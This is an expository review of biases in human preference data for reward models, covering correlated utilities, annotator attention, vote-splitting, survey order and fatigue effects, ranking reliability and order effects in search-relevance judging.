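The annotator in the earlier example decides that a story about a wise frog ought to be funny. Her decision helps two funny stories equally, so it cancels out when she compares them. Her choice then depends on the few details in which the stories differ, and she picks the better one more reliably.

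For example, let σ be 1 and let A, B and C have scores of 0.5, 0 and 0. A and B are near-copies with a correlation of 0.75, while C is unrelated to both, so k is 2 for A against B. A beats C 64% of the time and B 76% of the time, although B and C are equally good and each beats the other half the time. A model with one score per output has to predict the same win rate for A against both. Bakshi and colleagues prove more generally that unless all three correlations are equal, a single score per output can fit all three pairs only by coincidence. Their proof assumes normal noise, so it applies to the Bradley–Terry model only approximately. They found the predicted pattern in votes between related models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena.

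### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

Now suppose that A, B and C all have a score of 0. Every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, so pairwise votes can't reveal them. But when raters choose among all three, C wins 33% of the time if A and B are uncorrelated, 42% if their correlation is 0.75, and close to 50% if they are almost identical, as the car does against the two buses.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proved this for scores of any size. With three or more options and normal noise, infinitely many combinations of scores and correlations produce the same pairwise probabilities. For three outputs, the model has four free numbers, two for the gaps between scores and two for the shape of the noise, but the three pairs give only three probabilities, too few to determine them. Full rankings give five, because the probabilities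 of the six possible rankings sum to one. Pairwise votes and best-of-three choices together are enough to recover the ranking probabilities. For example, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is the probability that B beats C minus the probability that B is the best of the three.

Having enough numbers does not guarantee a unique answer, so the researchers also proved uniqueness geometrically. Only the differences between the three utilities matter, so one can draw each possible reaction to the outputs as a point on a plane. Three lines mark where two of the outputs tie, and they cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. One then stretches the plane until the cloud of points is round. The pairwise probabilities determine how far each line passes from the centre of the cloud, but not the angles between the lines. Each angle can be found from the share of points in the wedge between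 its two lines, because only one angle gives that share. The angles determine how much the cloud had to be stretched, and so the correlations. With more than three outputs, one solves each group of three and uses the pairs that the groups have in common to put the results on the same scale.

This method needs many judgements of the same options, which is realistic for types of sushi but not for AI outputs that one annotator reads once. Bakshi and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the correlation depends on something measurable, such as whether the same company made both models or how similarly two answers are worded.

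The practical gain may also be small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used data on sushi, jokes and films to predict a person's choice between two options from that person's ranking of four others. On one sushi dataset, the correlated model was right 68% of the time when trained on best-of-three choices and 65% when trained on pairs. Most of the accuracy came from the options' average popularity. A plain model that assumes Luce's axiom was right 66% of the time, and on most of the other datasets it did as well as the best-of-three version.

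### Differences the annotator misses

Near-copies can also be hard to tell apart. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds that an annotator prefers A to B as

$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B).$$

R is the value the annotator would give an output after thinking it through. The attention multiplier β falls when the relevant difference takes effort to find, and η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as screen position. An even split can therefore mean that the two outputs are equally good ("hard because close") or that annotators miss a large difference between them ("hard because hidden"). For example, two medical answers may be identical except for a dangerous dose in the fifth paragraph. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split between them would imply equal quality.

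In this example the two theories make opposite predictions. Correlated utilities make votes between near-copies more decisive, while limited attention makes them less decisive if the difference is hard to see. Both k and β multiply the gap between two outputs. Bakshi and colleagues count the decisive votes between related models as evidence against the attention account. But related models are not necessarily hard to tell apart, and voters who see no difference can declare a tie. The effect remains when the researchers include ties, so the objection weakens their case but does not overturn it. Both mechanisms could easily operate in the same dataset, correlated utilities for differences in the opening line and limited attention for errors in the fifth paragraph.

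Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators get every pair right. Xing gives an example in which A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. Suppose B correctly states a figure that C gets wrong, so C's error is obvious next to B but not next to A. The log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C, so A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair is equally common, B's higher win rate against C puts it first, with best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

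More labels of the same kind do not solve this, because for any set of true values, some combination of attention levels and biases produces the same votes. Even if the attention level is known, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which of two outputs is better.

### How the axiom can reward the less popular output

Assuming Luce's axiom when it is false can also make a reward model favour the type of output that fewer people prefer. Xu and colleagues imagine that 60% of annotators like one type of output and 40% like another. If the choice set contains two outputs of the popular type and one of the other, the majority splits its vote, so each popular output wins 30% of the time and the unpopular one wins 40%. Scores fitted to these choices put the unpopular output ahead by ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29, whereas choices between one output of each type would have put the popular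 one ahead by ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41. A language model trained to maximise the reward then learns to produce the less popular type.

The problem gets worse if the language model already writes mostly popular outputs. Suppose it produces the popular type with probability q, and each annotator picks a favourite from K outputs. Xu and his co-authors prove that the reward model favours the unpopular type if the majority's share of annotators is below

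$$\frac{q - q^K}{1 - q^K - (1-q)^K}.$$

If 80% of outputs are of the popular type, this threshold is 50% for pairs, 66% for best-of-four choices and 77% for best-of-nine.

The researchers also trained a reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-4 simulated the annotators and chose answers written by GPT-4 over those written by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. When each choice set had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted about 70% of test choices correctly. When each set had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The experiment used one prompt, simulated annotators and sets full of near-copies, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

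Splitting the best-of-three choice into pairs does not help, because each popular output still wins 30% of the time and loses to the unpopular one 40% of the time. Full rankings help because the majority ranks both popular outputs above the unpopular one. Each popular output therefore beats it in 60% of rankings, and using all pairs gives the correct gap of 0.41. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the whole rankings gives 0.69, which exaggerates the gap but gets the order right. In this respect, InstructGPT's rankings were safer than a best-of-four format. Meta probably also reduced vote-splitting by deliberately generating different answers for Community Alignment.

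### Models with context terms

Instead of avoiding near-copies, a developer can let an output's score depend on the rest of the choice set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, build on a formula that adds up the influence of the other options:

$$u_j(S) = v_j + \sum_{k} v_j(k) + \sum_{k<l} v_j(k,l) + \dots$$

Here $v_j$ is option $j$'s base value, $v_j(k)$ is the change caused by option $k$, and $v_j(k,l)$ is the further change when $k$ and $l$ are both present. The sums run over the other options in $S$. A similar option that takes votes from $j$ has a negative $v_j(k)$, and an inferior option that makes $j$ look good has a positive one. A compromise effect appears as a positive $v_j(k,l)$ when $k$ and $l$ are extremes on either side of $j$. If all the context terms are zero, Luce's axiom holds.

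One of their tests uses invented market shares for soft drinks. Coke and 7-Up split the market evenly when they are the only drinks. When Pepsi is added, it takes 49%, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. Adding Pepsi lowers the log-odds of Coke against 7-Up from 0 to −3.9, and the fitted model recovers this change.

With nine outputs, each output would have 256 terms, and most AI outputs appear in only one choice set. DeepHalo therefore uses a neural network to calculate the terms from the options' features. On data about shopping trips in San Francisco, terms involving at most two other options fitted almost as well as the full set. The model also predicted held-out trips better than a plain Luce model. The tests covered travel, hotel bookings and similar choices, but no AI outputs.

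Applying this to reward models raises a further difficulty, because a reward model has to score each text on its own. Choices show only how the context changes the difference between two options, so we cannot separate an output's base value from its context terms without an extra assumption, and the score would depend on that assumption.

### Telling the theories apart

Pairwise votes can test one consequence of Luce's axiom, that the log-odds of A over C equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Both correlated utilities and uneven attention break this rule, so a failure does not show which is responsible. More specific tests are possible:

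| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom | The odds between A and B are the same whichever third output is present | A repeatable change in those odds |
| Correlated utilities | Near-copies beat each other more decisively than their results against other outputs imply, and split votes when a third output is present | Votes between near-copies are closer to even than those results imply |
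| Limited attention | Votes become more decisive when annotators have more time or someone points out the difference | Extra time and help change nothing |
| Attraction effect | Adding an inferior output raises the share of the output that beats it | That share stays level or falls |
| Compromise effect | B gains on A when C makes B the middle option, and A gains on B when C makes A the middle option | The option most like C loses ground in both cases |

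Response times could help test the attention account. Xing analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Response times averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choices gave almost no information about the size of the difference. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, but annotation software could easily record response times.

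Bakshi and colleagues tested the similarity effect directly, using four language models as judges and answers to 200 prompts. Some sets contained two answers from related models and one from an outsider. In other sets, an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related pair. Luce's axiom implies that this replacement should not affect the odds between the other two answers. Across all prompts, the outsider's odds against the remaining related answer were about 10% higher when the set contained both related answers than when it contained the replacement, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 17%.

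Among choices within the same prompt, the average increase was only about 3%, and the interval included zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. So much of the overall shift may come from related models doing well on the same prompts. The smaller figure is more relevant to a reward model, which compares answers to the same prompt. Human annotators may behave differently from these judges.

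## Survey research: order of options, long questionnaires and lower ranks

The order of the options can also affect which one people choose. Survey researchers have tested this since the 1940s with split-ballot experiments, in which they give different versions of a questionnaire to different groups and compare the answers. Respondents in these experiments usually read or hear short phrases, so applying the results to long AI outputs requires some caution.

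### Reversing a list

In 1984 the General Social Survey, a recurring survey of American adults, showed people a card with 13 qualities that a child might have. Interviewers asked which three were the most desirable and which one of those was the most desirable, then asked the same about the least important. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, compared 905 people who saw the list in its usual order with 446 who saw it in reverse. The table gives the share of each group that put a quality among the top three.

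| Quality | Place on usual list | Place on reversed list | Chosen, usual list | Chosen, reversed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good manners | 1 | 13 | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Tries hard to succeed | 2 | 12 | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| Honest | 3 | 11 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 9 | 38.6% | 40.8% |
| Considerate of others | 11 | 3 | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Interested in how and why things happen | 12 | 2 | 17.9% | 24.9% |
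| Good student | 13 | 1 | 6.5% | 16.4% |

All six qualities near the ends of the list did better when they came early, by 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points. Honesty had the largest change but was so popular that it stayed in first place. Good manners fell from fifth to eleventh. People given the usual order were better educated than the other group, but Krosnick and Alwin argue that this difference probably hid part of the effect.

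Order made almost no difference to which qualities people chose as least important. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that by then respondents knew the list and had three fewer items to consider. If so, annotators who score every output before ranking them, as OpenAI's contractors did, may be less prone to order effects in the ranking than those who rank on a first reading, though order could still affect the scores.

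### Why early options win in print and late ones win aloud

Krosnick and Alwin explain the advantage of early options partly by *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on a good enough answer instead of weighing every option. Someone who reads down a card and stops at the first acceptable answer will favour options near the top. People are most tempted to do this when the list is long and several options are about equally good. Nine stories by the same language model fit both conditions fairly well.

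Even a few such people can produce a visible effect. Suppose four outputs are equally good, and 80% of annotators read all four and choose each equally often. The other 20% choose the first output they find acceptable. Each output has a 50% chance of being acceptable to them, and if they reject the first three, they choose the last. The first output then wins 30% of the time and the last wins 22.5%.

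Early options can also have an advantage among people who read the whole list. The first few options set a standard for the rest, and people have more attention to spare for them. Krosnick and Alwin think people mostly use this extra attention to find reasons for choosing an option.

The same theory predicts an advantage for late options, called a *recency effect*, when an interviewer reads the list aloud. (An advantage for early options is called a *primacy effect*.) Each new option interrupts the listener's thoughts about the previous one, and the interviewer usually pauses longest after the last one. The last option is also the freshest in memory.

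If satisficing is responsible, order effects should be larger among people who find the task difficult. Krosnick and Alwin compared respondents who had low vocabulary scores and no education beyond high school with respondents who had been to college and scored well. All six qualities near the ends of the list shifted significantly in the first group, but only one did in the second. The groups differed in size, which explains some of the contrast, but four of the six shifts were also substantially larger in the first group.

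The theory does not fit every experiment. Many found no order effect, and Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, say the field is full of apparently inconsistent findings. They propose that the direction of the effect depends on what an option makes people think. Extra attention helps a plausible option, because people think of reasons to agree with it, and hurts an implausible one, because they think of objections. By this account, an annotator looking for factual errors could judge the output she reads first more harshly.

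### Contrast and assimilation

The order of questions also affects answers. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser describe an experiment in which Americans were asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, compared with 48% when it followed a question about abortion in cases where the baby has a serious defect.

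This is a *contrast effect*, in which considering one item makes a later one seem more different from it. Not wanting another child may seem a weaker reason for an abortion to someone who has just thought about a serious defect. Some respondents may also have assumed that the second question was about pregnancies without such a defect.

In an *assimilation effect*, the later judgement moves towards the earlier one. In 1980, Schuman and Presser repeated a 1948 experiment that asked whether the United States should let in reporters from Communist countries. The share of people who said yes was 55% when this question came first and 75% when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should let in American reporters. Apparently, many respondents who had just said that American reporters should be let in thought it fair to treat reporters from Communist countries the same way.

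Contrast may make an ordinary story seem dull to an annotator who has just read a superb one. Assimilation may lead her to excuse a missing citation because she excused one in the previous answer and wants to be consistent. The risk of bias is greatest within a choice set, because the superb story affects only the stories she reads after it.

### Do people get worse as they go on?

In an experiment published in 2009, Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak told people that a web questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied the order of the questions. People answered later questions faster, wrote less, and gave more uniform answers. They also skipped later questions more often, as Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note. These are signs of less effort, though the speed could also come from practice.

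Other research on survey length has had mixed results. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites three studies that found larger measurement errors towards the end of a questionnaire, but considers the effects on web surveys less certain. *Surely Shorter is Better?* reports a 2021 experiment in Austria that compared a 50-minute questionnaire with a 35-minute one. The shorter version had a slightly higher response rate, but the results were otherwise similar.

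Conjoint experiments are closer to preference collection. Respondents see a table of attributes for two invented options, such as the age and party of two political candidates, and choose between them. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues asked people to make as many as 30 of these choices and found a detectable but limited increase in satisficing. In *Beyond the breaking point?* (2019), they instead added attributes to the tables. The estimated effects of the main attributes were generally stable, and satisficing again rose only modestly.

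Careless answers can produce stable results if people are about as careless on the first task as on the last. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published experiments and found that much of the variation in people's choices was random noise. This noise makes preferences look weaker than they are. If people accidentally give the opposite answer 20% of the time, an option that 60% of them prefer wins only 56% of the choices.

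In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019), Zhang, Taylor and colleagues asked survey questions on Facebook in random order and estimated how far the average answer to each one shifted between the beginning and the end of the survey. The largest shift was about 0.3 standard deviations. The question just before had an effect in only about 10% of possible question pairs. Those effects were mostly below 0.2 standard deviations, and they changed when the researchers analysed a different selection of pairs. A second survey of more than 12,000 people in four countries compared two chosen orders with a random one, and again found shifts of no more than about 0.3 standard deviations.

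These results put an upper bound on how much the average answer drifts, but they are weaker evidence about tiredness. If tired people answer more randomly without leaning towards either end of the scale, the average may barely move. The estimates of position effects also used only completed surveys, about 30% of the total, and people who tired quickly were probably more likely to give up.

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations could also matter more for AI outputs than for an opinion poll. Suppose an annotator rates two equally good outputs, one at the start of a session and one at the end, and becomes more generous by 0.3 standard deviations in between. If the ratings otherwise vary independently and normally, the later output gets the higher rating 58% of the time. Comparing the two outputs side by side avoids this problem, because the annotator judges both at the same point in the session.

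Side-by-side comparisons can become noisier, however. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, analysed 2,929 choices by 234 people in a Dutch study of intercity travellers' choice between train and car. Each traveller made about 13 choices between imaginary train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. Bradley and Daly fitted a model like Bradley–Terry but multiplied the gap between the two services' scores by a scale factor that could change during the interview. A smaller factor means the choice depends less on quality and more on chance.

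Relative to the second and third choices, the factor fell steadily, to 0.76 for the fourth and fifth, 0.57 for the tenth and eleventh, and 0.33 for the twelfth and thirteenth. A service chosen 80% of the time near the start would therefore have been chosen 69% of the time by the tenth choice and 61% by the twelfth. But the travellers' priorities hardly changed. Their answers implied that an hour of travel time was worth about 11 or 12 guilders, whether or not the model allowed for fatigue. Bradley and Daly recommend asking for no more than about ten comparisons.

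The interview software may have caused some of this decline. It stopped once it could infer a traveller's full ranking of nine services. This took only about 13 of the 36 possible pairs, so the software presumably skipped pairs whose answers it could work out. The last pairs would then tend to be between services the traveller liked about equally. Bradley and Daly checked their method by simulating answers to the same pairs that real travellers had seen, so the check could not reveal this problem. Conjoint experiments draw new random options for each task, so they are better evidence that people can make 30 short choices without getting much worse.

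### The bottom of a ranking

Length can also be a problem within a single ranking. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the choice for every place is equally noisy. Economists call this model the rank-ordered logit, and marketing researchers call it the exploded logit, according to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*. If the model is right, first choices alone should give the same scores as whole rankings, apart from sampling error.

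Often they do not. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, trace this finding back to the marketing researchers Randall Chapman and Richard Staelin, who published it in 1982. In 1987 the economists Jerry Hausman and Paul Ruud observed that estimated score gaps often shrink steadily as one adds lower ranks, as if people became less certain further down the list. They allowed the amount of noise to differ between ranks, which amounts to giving each place its own scale factor:

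$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\mu_i r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\mu_i r_j}}, \qquad \mu_1 = 1.$$

Here $r_i$ is again the score of the output in place $i$. If $\mu_2$ is 0.5, a score gap counts half as much in the choice for second place as in the choice for first, which is equivalent to doubling the noise. For the three frog stories, B would beat C for second place 59% of the time instead of 67%, and the probability of the ranking A, B, C would fall from 0.38 to 0.33.

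Bradley and Daly estimated these factors from interviews with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. The commuters ranked nine cards describing imaginary bus services by arranging them along a metre stick, with the best possible service at one end and the worst at the other. They did this three times, once each for service levels, bus stops and vehicles.

| Place being filled | Service levels | Bus stops | Vehicles | Expected from constant normal noise |
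|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Taken at face value, these factors mean that a score gap that gives one card an 80% chance of beating another in the contest for first place would give it only about a 57% chance in the contest for eighth. Bradley and Daly advise analysts to use only the first three or four places. Tiredness is just one possible cause, because people can arrange cards along a stick in any order, so they did not necessarily place the lowest cards last.

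### Careless people or the wrong noise?

Yan and Yoo offer an explanation that doesn't depend on careless respondents. The Plackett–Luce model requires Gumbel-distributed noise, because only then does the choice of second place work exactly like a fresh choice among the remaining options. With normally distributed noise, an option needs an unusually favourable impression to come first. Such impressions become rare so quickly that even a small advantage in quality makes a big difference, while chance plays a larger role in the lower ranks.

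In one of their examples, three options have true scores of 2.22, 1.11 and 0, and everyone ranks them with normally distributed noise that is the same at every rank. Fitting the standard model to unlimited first choices gives 2.33 and 1.30 for the first two options, while fitting it to full rankings gives 1.97 and 0.95. An analyst who assumed Gumbel noise would wrongly conclude that people had been less careful about second place, with a scale factor of about two-thirds.

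One can estimate how much of the Stockholm decline this would explain. Let $e_m$ be the expected value of the $m$-th largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. When the options are nearly equal, the apparent scale factor for place $m$ is proportional to

$$e_m - \frac{e_{m+1} + \dots + e_K}{K-m}.$$

For nine options, this gives the last column of the table. Constant normal noise would produce a decline about as large as the one Bradley and Daly found over the first few places of the service-level ranking, and most of the decline further down. But the observed factors for places 6 to 8 average about 0.25, compared with 0.38 from normal noise alone. The comparison is rough because some of the Stockholm cards were much better than others.

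Bradley and Daly tested whether their method could create a false decline. They simulated rankings with constant noise and found scale factors close to 1 at every rank. But they drew the noise from a Gumbel distribution, so their test could not detect the problem that Yan and Yoo describe.

In *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues fitted models with normal noise to two real sets of rankings. In the first, 91 Dutch students ranked six gaming platforms. The standard model showed a significant loss of reliability at several lower ranks, while the model with normal noise showed no significant loss. Its estimates still pointed towards less reliability, however, and 91 people may be too few to detect a modest decline. In the second, minibus operators in Hong Kong provided 903 rankings of four imaginary buses. Reliability fell significantly under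 both models, but much less under normal noise.

So people probably rank the bottom of a list less reliably, but the standard model exaggerates the difference. The average may also hide differences between people. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012) point out in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities* that some respondents cannot rank a whole list, and that using their complete rankings can bias the results substantially. Their model estimates how much of the list people can rank, so it can keep the lower ranks from those able to provide them.

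### A different rule at the bottom

People may also judge the worst options by different criteria than the best ones. A commuter might rank one bus first for its speed and another last because it is filthy. An annotator might choose the best story for its originality but sort the worst ones by their grammatical mistakes. In that case, no single set of scores would fit the whole list, even if people ranked the worst options carefully.

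The Stockholm results are consistent with this. Bradley and Daly's model fitted significantly better when they estimated separate weights for each place in the ranking than when they only let the amount of noise change. In 1991 Moshe Ben-Akiva and his colleagues also found that people's apparent priorities differed between ranks. Such differences between ranks can affect practical conclusions. A model with constant noise implied that commuters valued avoiding a change of bus about as much as a 20% shorter journey. A model that let the noise vary by rank implied that they valued avoiding the change more than twice as much as the shorter journey.

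Assuming the wrong noise distribution can also produce this pattern. In another example by Yan and Yoo, the noise is uniform, so every value within a fixed range is equally likely. When lower ranks are added, the best option's estimated lead over the middle option rises slightly, from 0.94 to 0.96, while the worst option's estimated deficit falls from 1.27 to 0.88. An analyst could easily mistake this for a change in priorities. It is unclear whether the wrong noise distribution could explain all of the improvement in fit that Bradley and Daly found.

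A more direct test would show people two options from the bottom of their own ranking again some days later and count how often they reverse the order. If they reverse it more often than they do for two equally close options from the top, they were less reliable at the bottom, whatever the distribution of the noise. If their answers are just as repeatable but depend on different qualities, they were using a different rule.

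### Annotators reading long texts

Professional annotators differ from survey respondents in ways that could make order effects either smaller or larger. OpenAI selected its contractors by testing them, and Krosnick and Alwin found smaller effects among people with more education and larger vocabularies. But weighing every option takes much more work when the options are nine stories instead of 13 phrases on a card. Payment may not solve this problem, because an annotator who earns a fixed amount per ranking can raise her hourly wage by skimming. The 17-point shift for honesty is therefore a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect in a preference dataset.

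Even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Outputs appear in writing, which should favour early ones. But an annotator can't take in nine stories at a glance, so she has to rely on memory, as she would with a spoken list, and she will remember the last story most clearly. An interface that keeps all the outputs in view might produce a primacy effect, while one that shows them one at a time might produce a recency effect.

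The evidence on fatigue is even harder to apply to annotators. Thirty choices between short tables take less reading than a few rankings of long answers. InstructGPT's contractors also averaged roughly 800 training prompts each, and none of the experiments above followed people through a full working day or over several weeks. Annotators may tire more than survey respondents, but they also have far more chance to learn the task.

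The Stockholm rankings are the closest match, since nine was also the largest number of outputs in an InstructGPT ranking. A bad AI output may still be easier to place than a bad bus service, because it often has an obvious fault, such as ignoring the instruction. But an annotator who knows that the developer wants good outputs may see little point in deciding which of two bad outputs is worse.

If the lower ranks are unreliable, the damage to a dataset of pairs is limited. In a ranking of nine, the choice of a winner determines eight of the 36 pairs, while the choices for places 6, 7 and 8 together determine only six. Those six pairs can contain very little information. For options of similar quality, the information in a comparison is proportional to the square of the scale factor, so at a factor of 0.24, about 17 comparisons would provide as much information as one from the top. OpenAI's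 training loss gives all 36 pairs the same weight.

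## Relevance-judging experiments in information retrieval

Evaluating search engines resembles an AI annotator's work more than answering a questionnaire does. People called assessors read one document after another and grade how well each one answers a query. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search, have tested since the 1980s whether the order of the documents affects the grades.

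### From grades to a ranking of search engines

Much of the field follows a procedure from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series that began in 1992. *Advanced Topics in Information Retrieval* (2014), a set of lecture slides, describes the steps. The organisers publish a collection of documents and a list of queries, and each team submits its search engine's results for every query. For each query, the organisers merge the top results from all the engines into one pool, and an assessor grades each document in it. In the early years, when the collections were mostly news articles, the assessors were retired analysts from the US National Security Agency.

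The grades determine each engine's score. A common measure is discounted cumulative gain,

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $g_i$ is the value of the document in place $i$. A typical choice is 0 for a nonrelevant document, 1 for a relevant one and 3 for a highly relevant one. Evaluators usually divide the result by the best possible score for the query, which gives normalised DCG (nDCG), and average over all queries.

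Suppose page A is highly relevant and page B is relevant. Engine X returns A, then a useless page, then B, and scores 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5. Engine Y returns B, then A, then a useless page, and scores 1 + 1.89 + 0 = 2.89. If the assessor grades A as only "relevant", X falls to 1.5 and Y to 1.63, so changing one grade changes which engine scores higher on this query.

### Grades depend on what came before

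Eisenberg and Barry (1988), in *Order effects*, found that the order in which people saw document descriptions influenced the relevance scores they gave. They gave people a query and 15 descriptions to score. Using relevance judgements from an earlier study, they showed the descriptions from most to least relevant to some people and in the opposite order to others. They tested both a scale from 1 to 7 and magnitude estimation, in which people may choose any number.

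Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, describe the pattern as hedging, in which people avoided very high and very low scores early on, perhaps to save them for later documents. But a contrast effect would look much the same in this design, because both effects make scores lower in the falling order than in the rising one. In the falling list, where the best descriptions came first, hedging lowers the scores of the good descriptions at the start, and contrast lowers the scores of the poor ones at the end. In the rising list, hedging raises the scores of the poor descriptions at the start, and contrast raises the scores of the good ones at the end.

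Huang and Wang (2004), in *The influence of document presentation order and number of documents judged*, found order effects when people judged 15, 30, 45 or 60 documents, but none with 5 or 75. They suggested that judging 75 documents exhausted people. If so, the missing order effect at 75 doesn't show that the judgments were reliable, because grades given almost at random do not depend on order or on quality. InstructGPT's choice sets of four to nine outputs fall mostly between 5 documents, where there was no order effect, and 15, where there was a clear one.

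Both experiments used a single query and printed documents. Sakai and colleagues also object that the experiments treated grades from an earlier round as correct. Some documents are at the top of a sorted list partly because they got high grades by luck, and their grades would tend to fall on a second reading in any order. Comparing grades from the descending order with grades from the ascending order avoids this problem, but comparing either with the original grades does not.

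The effect may also change direction within a list. Xu and Wang (2008) found that it followed a curve in reasonably long lists. They proposed several mechanisms that could combine to produce the curve, including learning during the task and more cursory reading.

In *The effect of threshold priming and need for cognition on relevance calibration*, Scholer, Kelly and colleagues (2013) had assessors grade 48 documents for each of three TREC queries on a four-point scale. The researchers controlled whether the first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, then compared the grades of the other 28. Assessors who started with low-relevance documents tended to grade the later ones more generously than those who started with medium- or high-relevance documents. This is called *threshold priming*, because early documents seem to set the threshold that later ones have to reach.

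The result strengthens the case for a contrast effect. Hedging can explain why people avoid extreme grades at the start, but it less easily explains why they grade identical documents differently after judging 20 others. Sakai and colleagues think the seven-point scale was probably the main cause of the earlier hedging, yet Scholer's assessors had only four grades. Scholer and his co-authors argue that people can recalibrate once they see a wider range of documents, so the bias need not last a whole session.

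Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz reported in 2015 that crowd workers grading search results tended to grade a document differently depending on the relevance of the one they had just graded. Researchers discuss this as anchoring, which usually means that a grade is pulled towards the previous one, whereas threshold priming pushes it away. A developer would have to measure the direction of the effect before adjusting for it, because a correction that assumes the wrong direction would make the grades worse.

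### Shuffle the documents or show the likely relevant ones first?

The organisers of search evaluations have disagreed for more than two decades about the order in which assessors should see documents. Ellen Voorhees explained that TREC's organisers sorted each pool by document identifier so that assessors could not tell which documents the engines had ranked highly. The organisers of NTCIR, a Japanese evaluation series, instead put the documents most likely to be relevant first. Noriko Kando attributed this choice to "comparative tests and interviews with assessors", but the details never appeared in print.

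NTCIR's current method orders documents for assessors by how many search engines returned them near the top of their results, and breaks ties by how high the engines ranked them. The aim is for assessors to learn quickly what a relevant document looks like, then work faster and agree more. In 2018 Damessie and colleagues found higher agreement with this order than with a random one, though they tested only eight queries with 30 documents each.

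In a much larger test, Sakai and colleagues hired 24 computer science students to grade 32,375 query–document pairs from 160 queries. Eight students graded each pair, four working from a shuffled list and four from a prioritised one, which produced 259,000 grades. The lists averaged about 200 documents, and the students did not know that the researchers were comparing two orders.

Order made little difference to speed or agreement. The students took about 13 to 16 seconds per document with either list, though prioritising may have helped them find the first highly relevant document sooner. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.433 for the shuffled lists and 0.423 for the prioritised ones.

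The effect on the ranking of search systems was clearer. Sakai and his co-authors ranked 36 systems with each of the eight sets of grades and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Thirty-six systems form 630 pairs, so one can convert τ into a number of reversed pairs.

| Rankings compared (by nDCG) | Mean τ | Reversed pairs out of 630 |
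|---|---|---|
| Both from shuffled lists | 0.892 | about 34 |
| Both from prioritised lists | 0.917 | about 26 |
| One from each | 0.842 | about 50 |

Switching to another set of grades from the same kind of list reverses about 30 pairs. Switching to the other kind of list reverses about 20 more, or 3% of all pairs.

Students working from prioritised lists gave far more "relevant" grades near the top. This may be because the sorting put relevant documents first, or because people overrate what they see early. Since students graded the same documents in both prioritised and shuffled order, the released data could help separate these explanations. If the documents at the top of the prioritised lists got better grades there than in the shuffled lists, the order probably inflated their grades.

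Prioritising did have one small advantage when grades were reused to evaluate new engines. Search researchers often reuse grades this way, but a new engine may return documents that nobody has graded. Sakai and colleagues simulated this by removing the documents that only one team had contributed and checking how much the ranking of engines changed. For nDCG, the average τ between the old and new rankings was 0.956 to 0.965 with grades from prioritised lists and 0.943 to 0.948 with grades from shuffled ones. Sakai and colleagues think this is because prioritising helps assessors identify relevant documents that many engines return, which a new engine will probably return too. An engine that finds relevant documents the others miss would benefit less.

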